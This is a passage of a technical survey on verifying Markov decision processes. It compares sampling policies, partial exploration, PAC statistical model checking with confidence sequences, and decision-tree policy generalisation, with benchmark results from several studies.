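This happened on the puddle tracks, where the lowest possible penalty is evidently 0, presumably because a careful driver can avoid every puddle. D'Argenio and colleagues could calculate a quality factor for 30 of the 40 instances. The factor was infinite for at least some settings on 13 of these, all puddle tracks, and for every setting on nine of them. The published factors are averages over three seeds, so a single seed that misses the zero makes the average infinite. An infinite factor is therefore very weak evidence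 about the rest of the front.

The factor also depends only on the worst point, so one front can contain another and still have the same factor. D'Argenio and colleagues instead ranked their own algorithms by hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area between the front and a reference point that is as bad as possible on both. Any front that strictly contains another has a larger hypervolume.

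The choice of reference point is arbitrary, however. With a reference point of zero success and 5 units of energy, the robot's true front has an area of 3.735, and missing the detour lowers it to 3.6, a loss of 3.6 per cent. With a reference energy of 10, the same mistake causes a loss of 6.7 per cent. The hypervolume can therefore show which of two fronts is better on the same model, but percentage losses can't be compared across models.

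### The results

The table shows some of the 40 instances. The ranges for sampling run from the best to the worst of the 54 settings.

| Instance | Objectives | States | Exact tool | Sampling | Quality factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sea treasure | 2 | 532,000 | 3.8 min | 2.4–22 s | 1.35–1.71 |
| Deep sea treasure | 2 | 26.1 million | over 1 h | 2.5–28 s | 1.71–3.08 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 2 | 409,000 | 7.6 s | 5.7–13 s | 6.84–20.3 |
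| Energy-aware scheduling | 2 | 10.7 million | 15 min | 5.6–13 s | 7.30–18.7 |
| Breakable bottles | 3 | 1,160 | 0.1 s | 1.8–4.4 s | 1.29–3.09 |
| Breakable bottles | 3 | 40.6 million | over 1 h | 9.8–28 s | 43.5–117 |
| Puddle world, ring | 2 | 28.3 million | 52 min | 8.2–16 s | infinite |
| Fruit tree | 2 | 2.7 billion | over 1 h | 2.7–11 s | unknown |
| Fruit tree | 6 | 317 | over 1 h | 10 s–8.4 min | 1.00–1.42 |
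| Resource gathering | 2 | 3,460 | 0.1 s | over 10 min | – |

The exact tools solved 27 of the 40 instances, ran out of time on 12 and stopped with an error on one. Sampling returned a front on 38, including all 12 on which the exact tools timed out, but its slowest settings took more than ten minutes on the two larger fruit trees with six objectives.

The number of states had little effect on how long sampling took. Sampling the fruit tree with two objectives took between 1.2 and 17 seconds with 77 states, and between 2.7 and 11 seconds with 2.7 billion.

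Speed alone is a poor reason to sample when an exact tool can finish. On the smaller scheduling model, both approaches took about ten seconds, and the sampled front was off by a factor of at least 6.84. The guarantee still holds for that front, but the front lies far below what a good policy could achieve, and an engineer could not have known this without the exact result.

D'Argenio and colleagues assume that the exact tools' fronts are correct, which could be wrong, since van Wijk found mistakes in leading tools. On most of the puddle tracks, the reference comes from mcsta's implementation of the method in *Tools and Algorithms for Sound Multi-Objective Probabilistic Model Checking*, which shares two authors with the sampling study. The deep sea, bottle and fruit tree results are more reliable because the true fronts follow from how the models are built. This is also why the table can give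 a quality factor for some instances that no exact tool solved.

### Running out of time is not running out of memory

None of the 12 failures was reported as a memory failure, so they don't show how large a model must be to exceed 128 GB of memory. For nine of the 12, D'Argenio and colleagues still got a state count from a tool, in one case 179 million. The tools could evidently explore these nine models, and the difficulty lay in the calculation that follows.

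Running times on the ring-shaped puddle track suggest how much longer the tools would have needed. mcsta took 5 minutes for 5.41 million states and 52 minutes for 28.3 million, so the time grew about tenfold while the number of states grew about fivefold. The largest version has 128 million states. mcsta would need about four hours for it if the time grew only in proportion to the states from there, and about seven if the earlier trend continued, so an overnight run might well produce the exact front.

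Storm's slow exact-fraction mode may also have caused the timeouts on deep sea treasure and breakable bottles. The experiment doesn't show how far Storm would have got with ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

D'Argenio and colleagues had to estimate the number of states by hand for the three largest instances, where memory would probably have been a problem. With 2.7 billion states, a single list of values takes 21.6 GB at eight bytes each. At the earlier rough estimate of 100 bytes per transition, storing the whole process with only one transition per state would take 270 GB, more than twice the computer's memory.

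An earlier version of the paper, which used a different set of 34 models, does report a memory failure. Storm ran out of memory and crashed after 23 minutes on the largest of a family of artificial models in which each layer has twice as many states as the one before. Sampling took 11 seconds on the same model. The later version replaced these models with the fruit trees, which grow in the same way, and the exact attempts on those ended at the one-hour limit.

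Memory failures were common in the test of Storm on 96 single-objective problems and stopped linear programming in the 2012 study of trade-offs, but the computers used had only 12 GB and 8 GB of memory, respectively.

Earlier editions of QComp concentrated on basic properties such as expected rewards. The 2023 edition turned to more advanced ones and proposed a first set of multi-objective benchmarks. The set is small and not very varied, and the exact tools can handle the models that D'Argenio and colleagues took from it, apart from one that ended in an error. Because the models the tools can handle fit into memory, they provide no newer evidence of where memory runs out. Finding that point would take a series of growing models, no tight time limit and a record of peak memory, as Hartmanns and Hermanns provided for single objectives in 2015.

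### Six objectives and 317 states

The exact tool failed to finish within an hour on the smallest fruit tree with six objectives, which has only 317 states, but took one second on a tree with two objectives and 2,560 states.

Optimising a weighted sum on 317 states takes almost no time, so the slowness must come from the number of weighted sums. The tree has seven levels of forks, so it has 2⁷ = 128 leaves. The designers placed the leaves' rewards on part of a sphere, where no point lies on a line between others, so every leaf can be a corner of the front. With two objectives, 127 line segments join the 128 corners, and the search with weight vectors has to test each segment once. With six objectives, the pieces between the corners are five-dimensional faces, and a standard result in geometry shows that 128 points in six dimensions can have as many as 325,376 such faces. This tree probably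 has far fewer, but the program also has to work out where the faces are and update them whenever it finds a new corner.

Anyone planning an exact analysis should therefore count the objectives as well as the states. Accepting lower accuracy would help, because the search could stop before testing every face, but dropping an objective or turning it into a fixed bound would help more.

Sampling is affected too, though less. The extra objectives require few additional runs, but the times rose from seconds to minutes. The slowest setting took 8.4 minutes on the tree with 317 states, compared with 17 seconds on the smallest tree with two objectives. The extra time probably goes into calculating with fronts in six dimensions, which faster simulation would not speed up. The quality stayed good, with factors between 1.00 and 1.42 on the small tree and between 1.31 and 1.53 on one with 41,000 states.

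### Why the fruit tree is easy and the bottles are hard

In the fruit tree with two nutrients, the leaves lie on the curve y = 1 − x². A leaf with more of one nutrient always has less of the other, so none dominates another. Whichever leaf a random policy reaches, there is some preference between the nutrients for which it does about as well as any other policy.

A few leaves are also enough to approximate the whole curve. Suppose sampling finds eleven leaves, at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. By choosing randomly between neighbouring leaves, a policy can reach every point on the straight lines between them. Halfway between x = 0 and x = 0.1, the line is at 0.995 and the curve at 0.9975, a gap of 0.0025. The gap is the same halfway along every other interval, and it doesn't depend on how many leaves the tree has. On the two smaller trees, the quality factor was between 1.01 and 1.08. On the largest,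 the true front has too many points for the factor to be calculated, but the structure is the same, so the sampled front is probably close there as well.

A run through the largest tree has only about 30 forks, so simulation remains fast. Each further level doubles the number of states but adds only one step to the run.

In the breakable bottles benchmark, one of the best policies is to carry one bottle across at a time, walking back for the next, so that nothing ever breaks. Suppose the walk takes five steps each way, with two options at every step, and the state includes how many steps the person has taken. The hash function then draws a new action for every step of every trip. A random policy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing the first round trip and about a 1 in a billion chance of completing three. A sample of 10,000 random policies will almost certainly include at least one that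 completes the first round trip, but none that completes three.

The measurements fit this explanation. The quality factor ranged from 1.29 to 3.09 on the smallest version, from 10.1 to 32.0 on one with 36,000 states, and from 43.5 to 117 on the largest. D'Argenio and colleagues give the model as an example of where their approach is unsuitable.

These differences depend on whether a larger model requires more correct decisions in a row. The number of states predicts them poorly. The largest scheduling model has 26 times as many states as the smallest, but the quality factor is nearly the same. In a model of a Mars rover, the number of states grew about ninefold, from 151,000 to 1.38 million, and the factor rose from 2.15–3.55 to 15.4–43.9.

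Resource gathering shows that sampling can fail on a tiny model. mcsta solved its 3,460 states in 0.1 seconds, while sampling returned nothing within ten minutes under any setting. The most likely reason is that a random policy can take a very long time to reach an end, even in a small model, and simulation has to follow every step. Value iteration avoids this because it updates each state's value directly, however often a run would pass through that state. In the earlier version of the experiment, D'Argenio and colleagues excluded two models because at least one run had exceeded 10,000 steps. The other model on which sampling ran out of time, a care home with 3.46 million states, is also the one on which the exact tool ended in an error.

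### The best settings

The fixed strategy budget algorithm (FSB), which replaces discarded policies with new ones, did best. An FSB setting won outright on hypervolume in 28 of the 40 instances, compared with five for the fixed iteration budget (FIB) and four for weight vector refinement (WVR). The other three instances had no winner because sampling ran out of time on two and several settings tied on the third.

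Dividing the budget among many policies also improved results. The three options were 100 initial policies with 1,000 runs each per round, 1,000 with 100 runs, and 3,333 with 30 runs. For 16 of the 18 combinations of algorithm and discard rule, the option with 3,333 policies did best on the most instances. Both findings suggest that trying more policies helps more than evaluating each one precisely. Starting from 3,333 policies, FSB can draw almost 10,000 in ten rounds, while FIB stays at 3,333 and WVR draws about half as many.

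The two exceptions both involve the most cautious rule, which discards a policy only if its confidence intervals lie entirely below those of a better one. With 30 runs per policy and the error probability split among 3,333 policies, Hoeffding's bound gives intervals that extend more than 0.4 either side of the estimate. Two measured success probabilities would have to differ by more than 0.8 before the rule could discard a policy, so it needs more runs per policy to be of any use.

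It is less certain which of the other rules is best. D'Argenio and colleagues recommend the simple rule, which compares only the averages. Within FSB, it gave the best result on 16 of 37 instances. Requiring the gap between the averages to exceed the better policy's error was best on nine, and requiring it to exceed the smaller of the two errors was best on eight. But when all algorithms were compared, FSB with the simple rule and 3,333 initial policies was the outright winner on only five instances, while the same setup with the other two rules won on nine and eight. An engineer could try all three rules, since each search usually takes less than a minute.

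The random seed can matter as much as the settings. On one of the puddle tracks, D'Argenio and colleagues ran the same algorithm with the same rule and budget from three seeds and got three clearly different fronts. Such variation is expected when a few rare policies determine the front. If one policy in 10,000 is good enough to extend the front, a search that draws 10,000 policies has about a 37 per cent chance of missing them all, so about one seed in three would produce a visibly worse front.

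Longer searches reduce this problem. On deep sea treasure, the incremental scheme, which keeps drawing new batches, came closer to the true front after 30 seconds than after 10, and closer still after 60. Another option is to merge the fronts from several seeds, but the searches then have to share the permitted error. For 90 per cent confidence in a front merged from three seeds, each search may have an error of only 0.033 instead of 0.1. With 20 surviving policies and two objectives, this makes the confidence intervals about 8 per cent wider, which is a small increase given that the searches cover three times as many policies.

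## Exploring part of a model, or estimating it from samples

Partial exploration and model learning both use samples to find upper and lower bounds on the best probability that any policy achieves. The upper bound shows how much better an untried policy might be, which sampling policies at random can't do. Partial exploration starts with a known model and uses simulated runs to decide which of its states to build. Model learning is for systems whose exact probabilities are unknown, and estimates them from observed transitions.

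### Building only the states that matter

Storm's sparse engine and mcsta build every reachable state before they start the calculation, as *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, combined the two steps. Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the success probability of each action, which start at 0 and 1. A state's lower bound is the highest lower bound among its actions, and its upper bound is the highest upper bound. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

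1. Simulate a run from the initial state. In each state, take the action with the highest upper bound and draw the next state. Stop at the target or at a state where the run has clearly failed.
2. Go back along the run from its end to its start. For each action taken, replace both bounds with the weighted averages of the bounds of its possible next states.
3. Stop if the two bounds of the initial state are close enough.

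The delivery robot example shows how the bounds meet. For now, the robot can't turn back at the crossing, so it chooses only between the yard, which succeeds with probability 0.8, and the street, with probability 5/6. For simplicity, assume each run by the street updates the crossing once.

| Run | Action at depot | Bounds, yard | Bounds, street | Bounds, depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
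| 1 | street | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | yard | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| 3 | street | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.86 | 0.8 to 0.86 |
| 4 | street | 0.8 | 0.78 to 0.844 | 0.8 to 0.844 |
| 5 | street | 0.8 | 0.812 to 0.838 | 0.812 to 0.838 |
| 6 | street | 0.8 | 0.825 to 0.835 | 0.825 to 0.835 |

Taking the action with the highest upper bound is useful because it raises the action's lower bound if the action is good, and otherwise lowers its upper bound until another action has a higher one. After run 2, the algorithm never returns to the yard, because the upper bound for the street can't fall below 5/6.

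This is how the algorithm avoids building states reachable only through a poor action. Suppose the yard were a maze with a million states, and the robot got stuck at its gate with probability 0.2. A single run would lower the upper bound for the yard to 0.8 or less, and the algorithm would never build the rest of the maze.

Partial exploration can also skip states that are very unlikely to be reached. *Playing Games with your PET* (Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2024) gives the example of a computer that picks an address in a nearly empty network. What the computer does after ten collisions in a row hardly affects its overall chance of success. If each attempt has a 1/8 chance of hitting a taken address, seven collisions in a row happen about once in 2.1 million cases. An algorithm that has explored everything up to that point can leave the bounds for later states at 0 and 1 and still give an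 answer accurate to within 10⁻⁶. For an accuracy of 0.01, it can stop after three collisions.

The algorithm uses random runs only to choose which parts of the model to analyse. It computes the bounds from the model's true probabilities, so apart from rounding they are always correct, unlike a confidence interval. An unlucky series of runs only makes the algorithm slower.

In their later *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, however, Brázdil and colleagues show that choosing the action with the highest upper bound on the probability of success can produce a very bad policy. Suppose a safe action succeeds with probability 0.5, while a risky one fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the same state. A policy that always takes the risky action is certain to fail, but the action's upper bound falls only gradually, from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81 and so on.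 If the permitted gap between the bounds is 0.05, the algorithm stops when the upper bound reaches 0.53, and the risky action still has the highest upper bound. The safe action has the highest lower bound, so choosing by lower bound avoids the problem here.

### Loops that block the upper bound

The example left out the robot's option of turning back at the crossing. With this option, the upper bounds at the depot and the crossing stay at 1, as in interval iteration. The runs are also affected, because once the algorithm has lowered the upper bounds of *yard* and *go*, it always chooses *street* and *back*, so the robot moves back and forth between the two places and the run never ends.

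Interval iteration solves this by finding all such loops, called end components, in advance, which requires the whole model. Brázdil and colleagues look for them during the exploration instead. Their algorithm interrupts a run after a certain number of steps and searches the explored states for end components. All possible next states of the actions in these states are known, so any end component it finds is also one in the full model, even if most of that model isn't in memory yet.

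The algorithm then merges the end component into one state and keeps only the actions that can lead out of it. For the robot, the depot and the crossing become a single state with the actions *yard* and *go*. Merging them doesn't change the answer, because the robot can get from either place to the other with certainty, so the best achievable probability is the same at both. The upper bound for *go* is now 0.5 plus 0.4 times the upper bound of the merged state, and it falls towards 5/6 as the algorithm repeats the update. An end component has value 1 if it contains a target, and value 0 if it contains no target and has no way out.

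### How much of the model stayed unbuilt

Brázdil and colleagues added the algorithm to PRISM and compared it with PRISM's fastest engine on four models. The table shows some of the running times for a version that always moves to whichever next state has the widest gap between its bounds.

| Model | States | PRISM | Partial exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | 5.5 million | 304 s | 3.9 s |
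| Wireless network | 345,000 | 7.4 s | 0.48 s |
| Wireless network | 5.0 million | 83 s | 0.43 s |
| FireWire with deadline | 19.2 million | 245 s | 7.9 s |
| Mars rover | 26.6 million | 251 s | 2.4 s |

On average, the algorithm visited about a thousandth of the states. In the wireless network, having 15 times as many states did not change the running time, so the added states evidently had little effect on the result.

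On the Mars rover model, the running time depended heavily on how the method chose the next state. In one setting, some states that are important for the result are very unlikely. A version that drew the next state with the model's own probabilities rarely reached them and took 67 seconds instead of 2.4. Rare events can therefore slow the method down, but they can't make it report a false zero, as a simulation that observed no failures would.

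All four models suited the method. In the later article, Brázdil and colleagues write that its usefulness depends heavily on the model's structure, and that in some cases it has to explore practically everything and saves nothing. They give no figures. The method has to keep exploring because the bounds can't meet while a promising policy still has a substantial chance of leaving the explored part. If a model begins by drawing one of a million equally likely conditions, and what follows differs for each, an accuracy of 0.01 can require exploring about 990,000 of them. The model with two randomly moving obstacles is probably similar, because chance spreads its runs over a million states.

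Meggendorfer and Weininger's Partial Exploration Tool (PET) implements the approach. The 2024 version covers reachability probabilities and long-run averages, and also games in which two players have opposite goals. It doesn't support totals, such as the energy used until delivery, which Meggendorfer and Weininger call practically incompatible with their approach. One likely difficulty is that an unexplored state could add any amount of energy use, whereas a probability is never above 1. PET therefore can't compute the robot's trade-off between reliability and energy.

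Partial exploration might also be useful for a learned policy if the program queried the network in each state it builds, as COOL-MC does. The program would not have to query the network in states it never builds, which would save a lot of time with a slow language model.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

All of this assumes that the probabilities in the model are correct, but they often come from data. The transition probabilities of the sepsis model, for example, are estimates from patient records, so an exact calculation on that model may still give the wrong answer for real patients.

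The best guarantee available here is that a result is probably approximately correct (PAC). If the user chooses a permitted error of 0.05 and a confidence level of 90 per cent, for instance, the program must return a value within 0.05 of the true one with a probability of at least 0.9.

Whether this is possible depends on what the program knows about the system. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish three cases:

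- White box: the program knows all transition probabilities.
- Grey box: the program knows which states can follow each action, but not how likely they are.
- Black box: the program doesn't even know which states can follow. It only knows a minimum, p_min, below which no transition probability in the system lies unless it is zero.

Verifying a black box requires this minimum because a program can't otherwise rule out transitions it has never seen. Suppose a robot has tried an action 1,000 times without getting stuck. If p_min is 0.01 and the action could make the robot stick, the chance of never seeing this in 1,000 tries is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Without a minimum, the robot might get stuck once in a billion tries, and 1,000 tries would provide almost no evidence about whether it could.

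Such a tiny probability matters because the runs have no time limit. A robot that repeats the action forever is certain to get stuck eventually if the probability is one in a billion, but will never get stuck if it is zero. The true probability of getting stuck is therefore either 1 or 0, and no finite number of samples can show which. If the runs ended after 100 steps, the same uncertainty would change this probability by at most one in ten million.

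In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) consider it a fairly light assumption to know p_min, a lower bound on the transition probabilities. For a model in the PRISM language, a program can compute such a bound from the text without building any states, and for chemical reactions, researchers typically know limits on the reaction rates. For other systems, a grey box is more realistic, since an engineer may know that a message can get lost but not how often.

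A program can turn a black box into a grey one by using part of its permitted error to find the possible next states. Suppose p_min is 0.1, and the samples show with sufficient confidence that the three outcomes of *go* seen so far have probabilities of at least 0.47, 0.38 and 0.08. These add up to 0.93, which leaves at most 0.07 for other outcomes. A fourth outcome would need a probability of at least 0.1, so there is none.

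### Sampling, inferring, solving

In 2014, Brázdil and colleagues also presented a method for black boxes, based on a learning algorithm called delayed Q-learning. It stores only a few numbers per action and changes a bound only after averaging over many observed next states. They used it to prove that two-sided guarantees are possible, although their later article corrected an error in the proof, which had treated dependent events as independent. The method is far too slow for practical use. Ashok and colleagues point out that even for a 12-state Markov chain, it can need longer than the age of the universe to update a single value.

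Ashok and colleagues made the approach practical by learning the model itself, and most later methods do the same. They repeat a loop:

1. Sample: run the system and count how often each action leads to each next state.
2. Infer: calculate a confidence interval for every transition probability.
3. Solve: find the lowest and highest values that the best success probability could have if the true probabilities lie in these intervals.
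4. If the two values are too far apart, collect more samples and repeat.

An interval MDP is a model that gives a range instead of a single number for each probability. Suppose that in 1,000 tries of *go*, the robot delivered the parcel 500 times, stayed at the crossing 400 times and got stuck 100 times. By Hoeffding's inequality, all three shares are within 0.05 of the true probabilities with about 96 per cent confidence. The ranges are therefore 0.45 to 0.55 for delivery, 0.35 to 0.45 for staying and 0.05 to 0.15 for getting stuck.

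For the lower bound, the solver uses the worst combination of probabilities that adds up to 1, which is 0.45 for delivery, 0.40 for waiting and 0.15 for getting stuck. The success probability is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. The best combination gives an upper bound of 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.05), or about 0.917. Each range is only 0.1 wide, but the bounds are 0.167 apart because the robot may have to try several times. If 1,000 trips through the yard also gave a success rate of 0.8 ± 0.05, the data wouldn't yet show which route is better.

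For larger models, a variant of value iteration does this calculation. Each update shifts as much probability as the ranges allow to the next states with the lowest values for the lower bound, or to those with the highest values for the upper bound. Storm now supports interval MDPs too, as Volk and colleagues show in their tutorial.

### Repeating a test until it looks right

The loop has a statistical fault that most researchers overlooked. A 95 per cent confidence interval has its guarantee only if the number of samples doesn't depend on the results, but in the loop the program uses the results to decide whether to continue. If the user permits an error of 5 per cent, most of these methods use the whole 5 per cent every time they calculate the intervals, on the grounds that only the last calculation counts.

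Recalculating a confidence interval as samples accumulate increases the chance that at least one of the intervals misses the true value. For an ordinary 95 per cent interval recalculated after each equal batch of samples, that chance is about 14 per cent over five batches and about 25 per cent over 20. The final result is then unreliable if the program is more likely to stop when the interval is wrong.

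Kueffner and colleagues construct a small example in which this always happens. A system moves from state 1 to state 2 with an unknown probability p and otherwise fails. From state 2 it always reaches the target, so the true success probability is p. Suppose the program has many samples from state 1 but too few from state 2 to draw any conclusion, so the interval for the second step runs from 0 to 1. The interval for the whole system then runs from 0 to u, where u is the upper limit for p. If the width at which the program stops happens to equal p, the program stops as soon as u falls below p, which is when the interval no longer contains the true value.

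This is bound to happen if the program runs long enough. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that a running average will keep differing from the true value by more than any fixed number of standard errors, however rarely. The program therefore returns a wrong interval with probability 1, even though each interval had at least a 95 per cent chance of being correct.

Kueffner and colleagues list seven methods that use the loop and find that six of them reuse the whole permitted error, which invalidates their proofs. One of the six is *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022), which gave the first such guarantee for long-run average rewards in a black box. The exception is Ashok and colleagues' method, but a bug in its published program kept the program from dividing the error properly.

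The published results may still be correct even though the proof is invalid. The example depends on an unfortunate choice of samples and stopping width. Earlier work had shown that Clopper–Pearson intervals fail in such a loop for certain settings. But Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which the existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality failed reliably, because the intervals from this inequality are much wider than necessary. Budde and colleagues found that less cautious formulas can fail far more often than they should when simulations stop as soon as the interval looks narrow enough.

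### Intervals that hold at every moment

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error among the repetitions, as D'Argenio and colleagues do with their batches of policies. Ashok and colleagues halve the share each time. Halving is valid but can use more samples than necessary, and if the program checks at regular intervals, it never gives a precise answer. With a check after every 100 samples of an action, the Hoeffding interval for a transition probability never becomes narrower than ±0.059, because the permitted error shrinks too fast for the new samples to compensate. Ashok and colleagues avoid this by making the gaps between checks longer and longer.

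A confidence sequence is a better solution. It provides a new interval after every sample, and for a 95 per cent confidence sequence, the probability that all these intervals are correct is 95 per cent. Ordinary 95 per cent intervals computed after 1,000 and 2,000 samples are each correct with a probability of 95 per cent, but they may fail in different cases, so the probability that both are correct can be lower. With a confidence sequence, the program can check the results after any sample and stop at any point without weakening the guarantee.

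Dividing the error treats each look as a separate experiment, although the average after 1,001 samples is almost the same as after 1,000. Confidence sequences take this overlap into account, so the extra safety requires only a small additional term, which grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of samples. This double logarithm is about 2.6 for a million samples and 3.3 for a trillion.

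One way to construct such a sequence resembles betting. Suppose we want to know whether an action's success probability could be 0.5. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and predicts a success probability of 0.8. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the true probability is 0.5, the two factors average 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5 per cent chance of *ever* reaching 20. After 13 successes and 3 failures, it stands at about 28.8, so we can rule out 0.5 at the 5 per cent level.

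The program does this for every possible success probability at once, and the values it hasn't ruled out form the interval. It can base each prediction on the samples so far, provided it fixes the prediction before the next sample arrives, so it doesn't need a lucky guess such as 0.8.

Kueffner and colleagues also developed a test that uses complete distributions over an action's outcomes instead of a separate interval for each transition. When *go* has three possible outcomes, the older methods calculate three intervals, each with a third of the action's permitted error. The new test takes all the distributions over the three outcomes that the data haven't ruled out, and uses their lowest and highest average values as the lower and upper bounds.

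The program divides the permitted error once among all state-action pairs and runs a separate confidence sequence for each. It can update its bounds after every sample and use them immediately to choose the next action, much as partial exploration does.

### Fifty times fewer samples

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 variants on standard benchmark models with 62 to 345,120 states. They counted samples instead of seconds, because sampling a real system usually takes much longer than the calculation. For each model, they divided the number of samples each variant needed by the number the best variant needed, then took the geometric mean over all models. A score of 1 would mean a variant needed the fewest samples on every model.

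| Variant | Score |
|---|---|
| Confidence sequence, new test on whole distributions | 1.3 |
| Confidence sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality | 2.2 |
| Loop, Clopper–Pearson, error share falling slowly | 5.9 |
| Loop, Clopper–Pearson, error share halved each time | 19 |
| Ashok and colleagues, corrected | 50 |

The headline claim that the new approach needs 50 times fewer samples on average comes from the 50 in the last row. That figure compares the older method with whichever variant did best on each model, which nobody can know in advance. Compared with the new test alone, the factor is 50 / 1.3, or about 38. Much of this gain doesn't require confidence sequences, since a well-tuned version of the old loop scored 5.9, about 4.5 times the new test's score. Timeouts also affect the scores, because Kueffner and colleagues counted each one as twice the result of the worst variant. The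 new test timed out on one model, and without that model its score would be 1.1.

The sample counts are still high for such small models. On a pursuit model with 613 states, the new test needed about 317,000 samples, compared with 10 million for the corrected older method. The permitted error was 0.2, which is large for a probability, and it was 0.9 for one wireless network with 189,703 states. By comparison, simulating a single known policy takes at most 18,445 runs for an error of 0.01. Learning is harder because it requires estimating the effects of every promising action in every state that matters.

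The program also has to let the system fail. It restarts from the initial state after each run and deliberately tries actions with unknown risks, which is acceptable in a simulator but often not with a real robot or patient. If only a fixed set of past records is available, as with sepsis, the program can still calculate valid bounds, but they may be too far apart to be useful.

### Sampling without saving memory

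Partial exploration stores bounds for every action in the states it has visited, so its memory use depends on how much of the model it has to explore, which in the worst case is all of it. On the benchmarks from 2014, exploring a thousandth of the states was enough, but a user generally can't know before trying whether such a small fraction will be enough.

Most learning methods need at least as much memory as an ordinary model checker for the states they explore, because they store the whole transition graph of those states and a count of how often each transition was observed. For the full platelet model, which has 20.4 million transitions, the counts would add 163 megabytes at eight bytes each. The new method by Kueffner and colleagues avoids solving an interval model for the whole system at once, but it also needs the observations for every action sampled.

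Delayed Q-learning uses less memory than learning the transitions, because it doesn't store individual transitions. Ashok and colleagues give its memory requirement as proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. Learning the transitions can multiply this by the number of states if every state can follow every action, but the difference is small in most practical models, where an action has only a few possible next states. Both requirements grow with the model, unlike those of simulating a single policy or drawing policies by number.

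Each estimate also needs more samples in a larger model, because all state-action pairs share the permitted error probability. With ten million pairs and a total error probability of 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 6.4 times as many samples for an interval of the same width as it would if a single pair had the whole 0.1.

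## From small solved models to huge ones: generalising exact policies with decision trees

Many huge models have small versions. For example, the descriptions of a network protocol with three stations and one with thirteen may differ only in a constant. A model checker may solve the small version in seconds but run out of resources on the large one. *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) solves the small versions exactly, turns the optimal policies into a few general rules and applies these rules to the large version. It carries over the decisions rather than the probabilities, because the best action often stays the same as a model grows, even when the chance of success changes a lot.

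The idea appeared earlier in *Extrapolation of an Optimal Policy using Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking* (2018). Rataj and Woźna-Szcześniak solved several small models and used the results to guess a formula for the boundary between states that need different actions.

### From a table of decisions to a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the variables of a state, and every path through the questions ends in an action. Azeem and colleagues obtain one as follows:

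1. Choose one or more parameter values for which a model checker can find an optimal policy.
2. Solve each of these versions. List every state that can occur under the optimal policy, together with the action chosen there, and leave out goal states.
3. Combine the lists and find the question of the form "is this variable greater than c?" that best separates the actions. Repeat this within both halves until no further split is possible. If the same state appears with different actions, the most frequent one wins.
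4. In the large version, follow the questions for the current state and take the action at the end. If that action isn't available, pick an available one at random. In the experiments, this never happened.

The tree takes up the same amount of memory whatever the size of the model it controls.

Actions need names that keep their meaning as the model grows. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard test model, philosophers sit around a table and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. A model checker may number the actions so that action 3 means "the first philosopher eats" when there are three philosophers but "the fourth philosopher thinks" when there are four. Azeem and colleagues therefore give every command in the PRISM text its own label and train the tree on the labels.

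### A robot with a small battery

In this made-up example, a robot has to deliver n parcels, one per trip, and its battery holds enough charge for a single trip. At the depot it can *deliver* or *charge*. Trips always succeed unless the battery is empty, in which case the robot gets stranded. Each charge has a 0.001 probability of ruining the battery, which ends the run. The robot starts with a full battery and should maximise its probability of delivering everything. For two and three parcels, the optimal policies contain these decisions:

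| Parcels left | Trips left in battery | Action | Occurs with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | deliver | 3 parcels |
| 2 | 1 | deliver | 2 and 3 parcels |
| 2 | 0 | charge | 3 parcels |
| 1 | 1 | deliver | 2 and 3 parcels |
| 1 | 0 | charge | 2 and 3 parcels |

The tree chooses between the two actions by testing only whether any charge is left. With 100 parcels, a robot that follows this tree charges 99 times and succeeds with probability 0.999⁹⁹, or about 0.906. No policy can do better, since every parcel after the first needs a charge. Azeem and colleagues give a similar example with a chain of blocks, where a tree learned from a five-state version is optimal for any number of blocks. For 10¹⁵ blocks, a table of the same policy would have about two quadrillion rows.

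Now suppose the battery holds enough charge for four trips. With two or three parcels the robot never needs to charge, so every decision in the lists is *deliver* and the tree contains no questions. This tree is optimal for up to four parcels. With 100 parcels, the robot sets off on its fifth trip with an empty battery and is certain to fail, whereas the best policy charges 24 times and succeeds with probability 0.976.

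Training on five parcels as well would add a version in which the robot has to charge, but this might still not produce the best rule. With five parcels the robot needs exactly one charge, and the timing makes no difference. If the model checker happens to return a policy that charges when the battery is empty, the tree is optimal for 100 parcels too. If it returns one that charges after the first trip, the tree's rule is to charge whenever at least four parcels are left and the battery isn't full. With 100 parcels, a robot following this rule charges 96 times and succeeds with probability 0.908.

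### Twenty-one test cases

Azeem and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmark models, and every objective was the probability of reaching a target. A test case consists of a model, a property and one parameter that grows. They compared the trees with Storm, which had an hour and 8 GB of memory per run, and with smart sampling, which searches randomly drawn policies. As a baseline, they simulated a policy that makes a fresh random choice in every state. The table shows some of the values, where "max" marks a probability to be maximised and "min" one to be minimised.

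| Test case | Learned from | Tested on | Storm | Tree | Smart sampling | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet, some station succeeds (min) | 2 and 3 stations | 5 stations | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| FireWire with deadline (min) | delay 3 | delay 21 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
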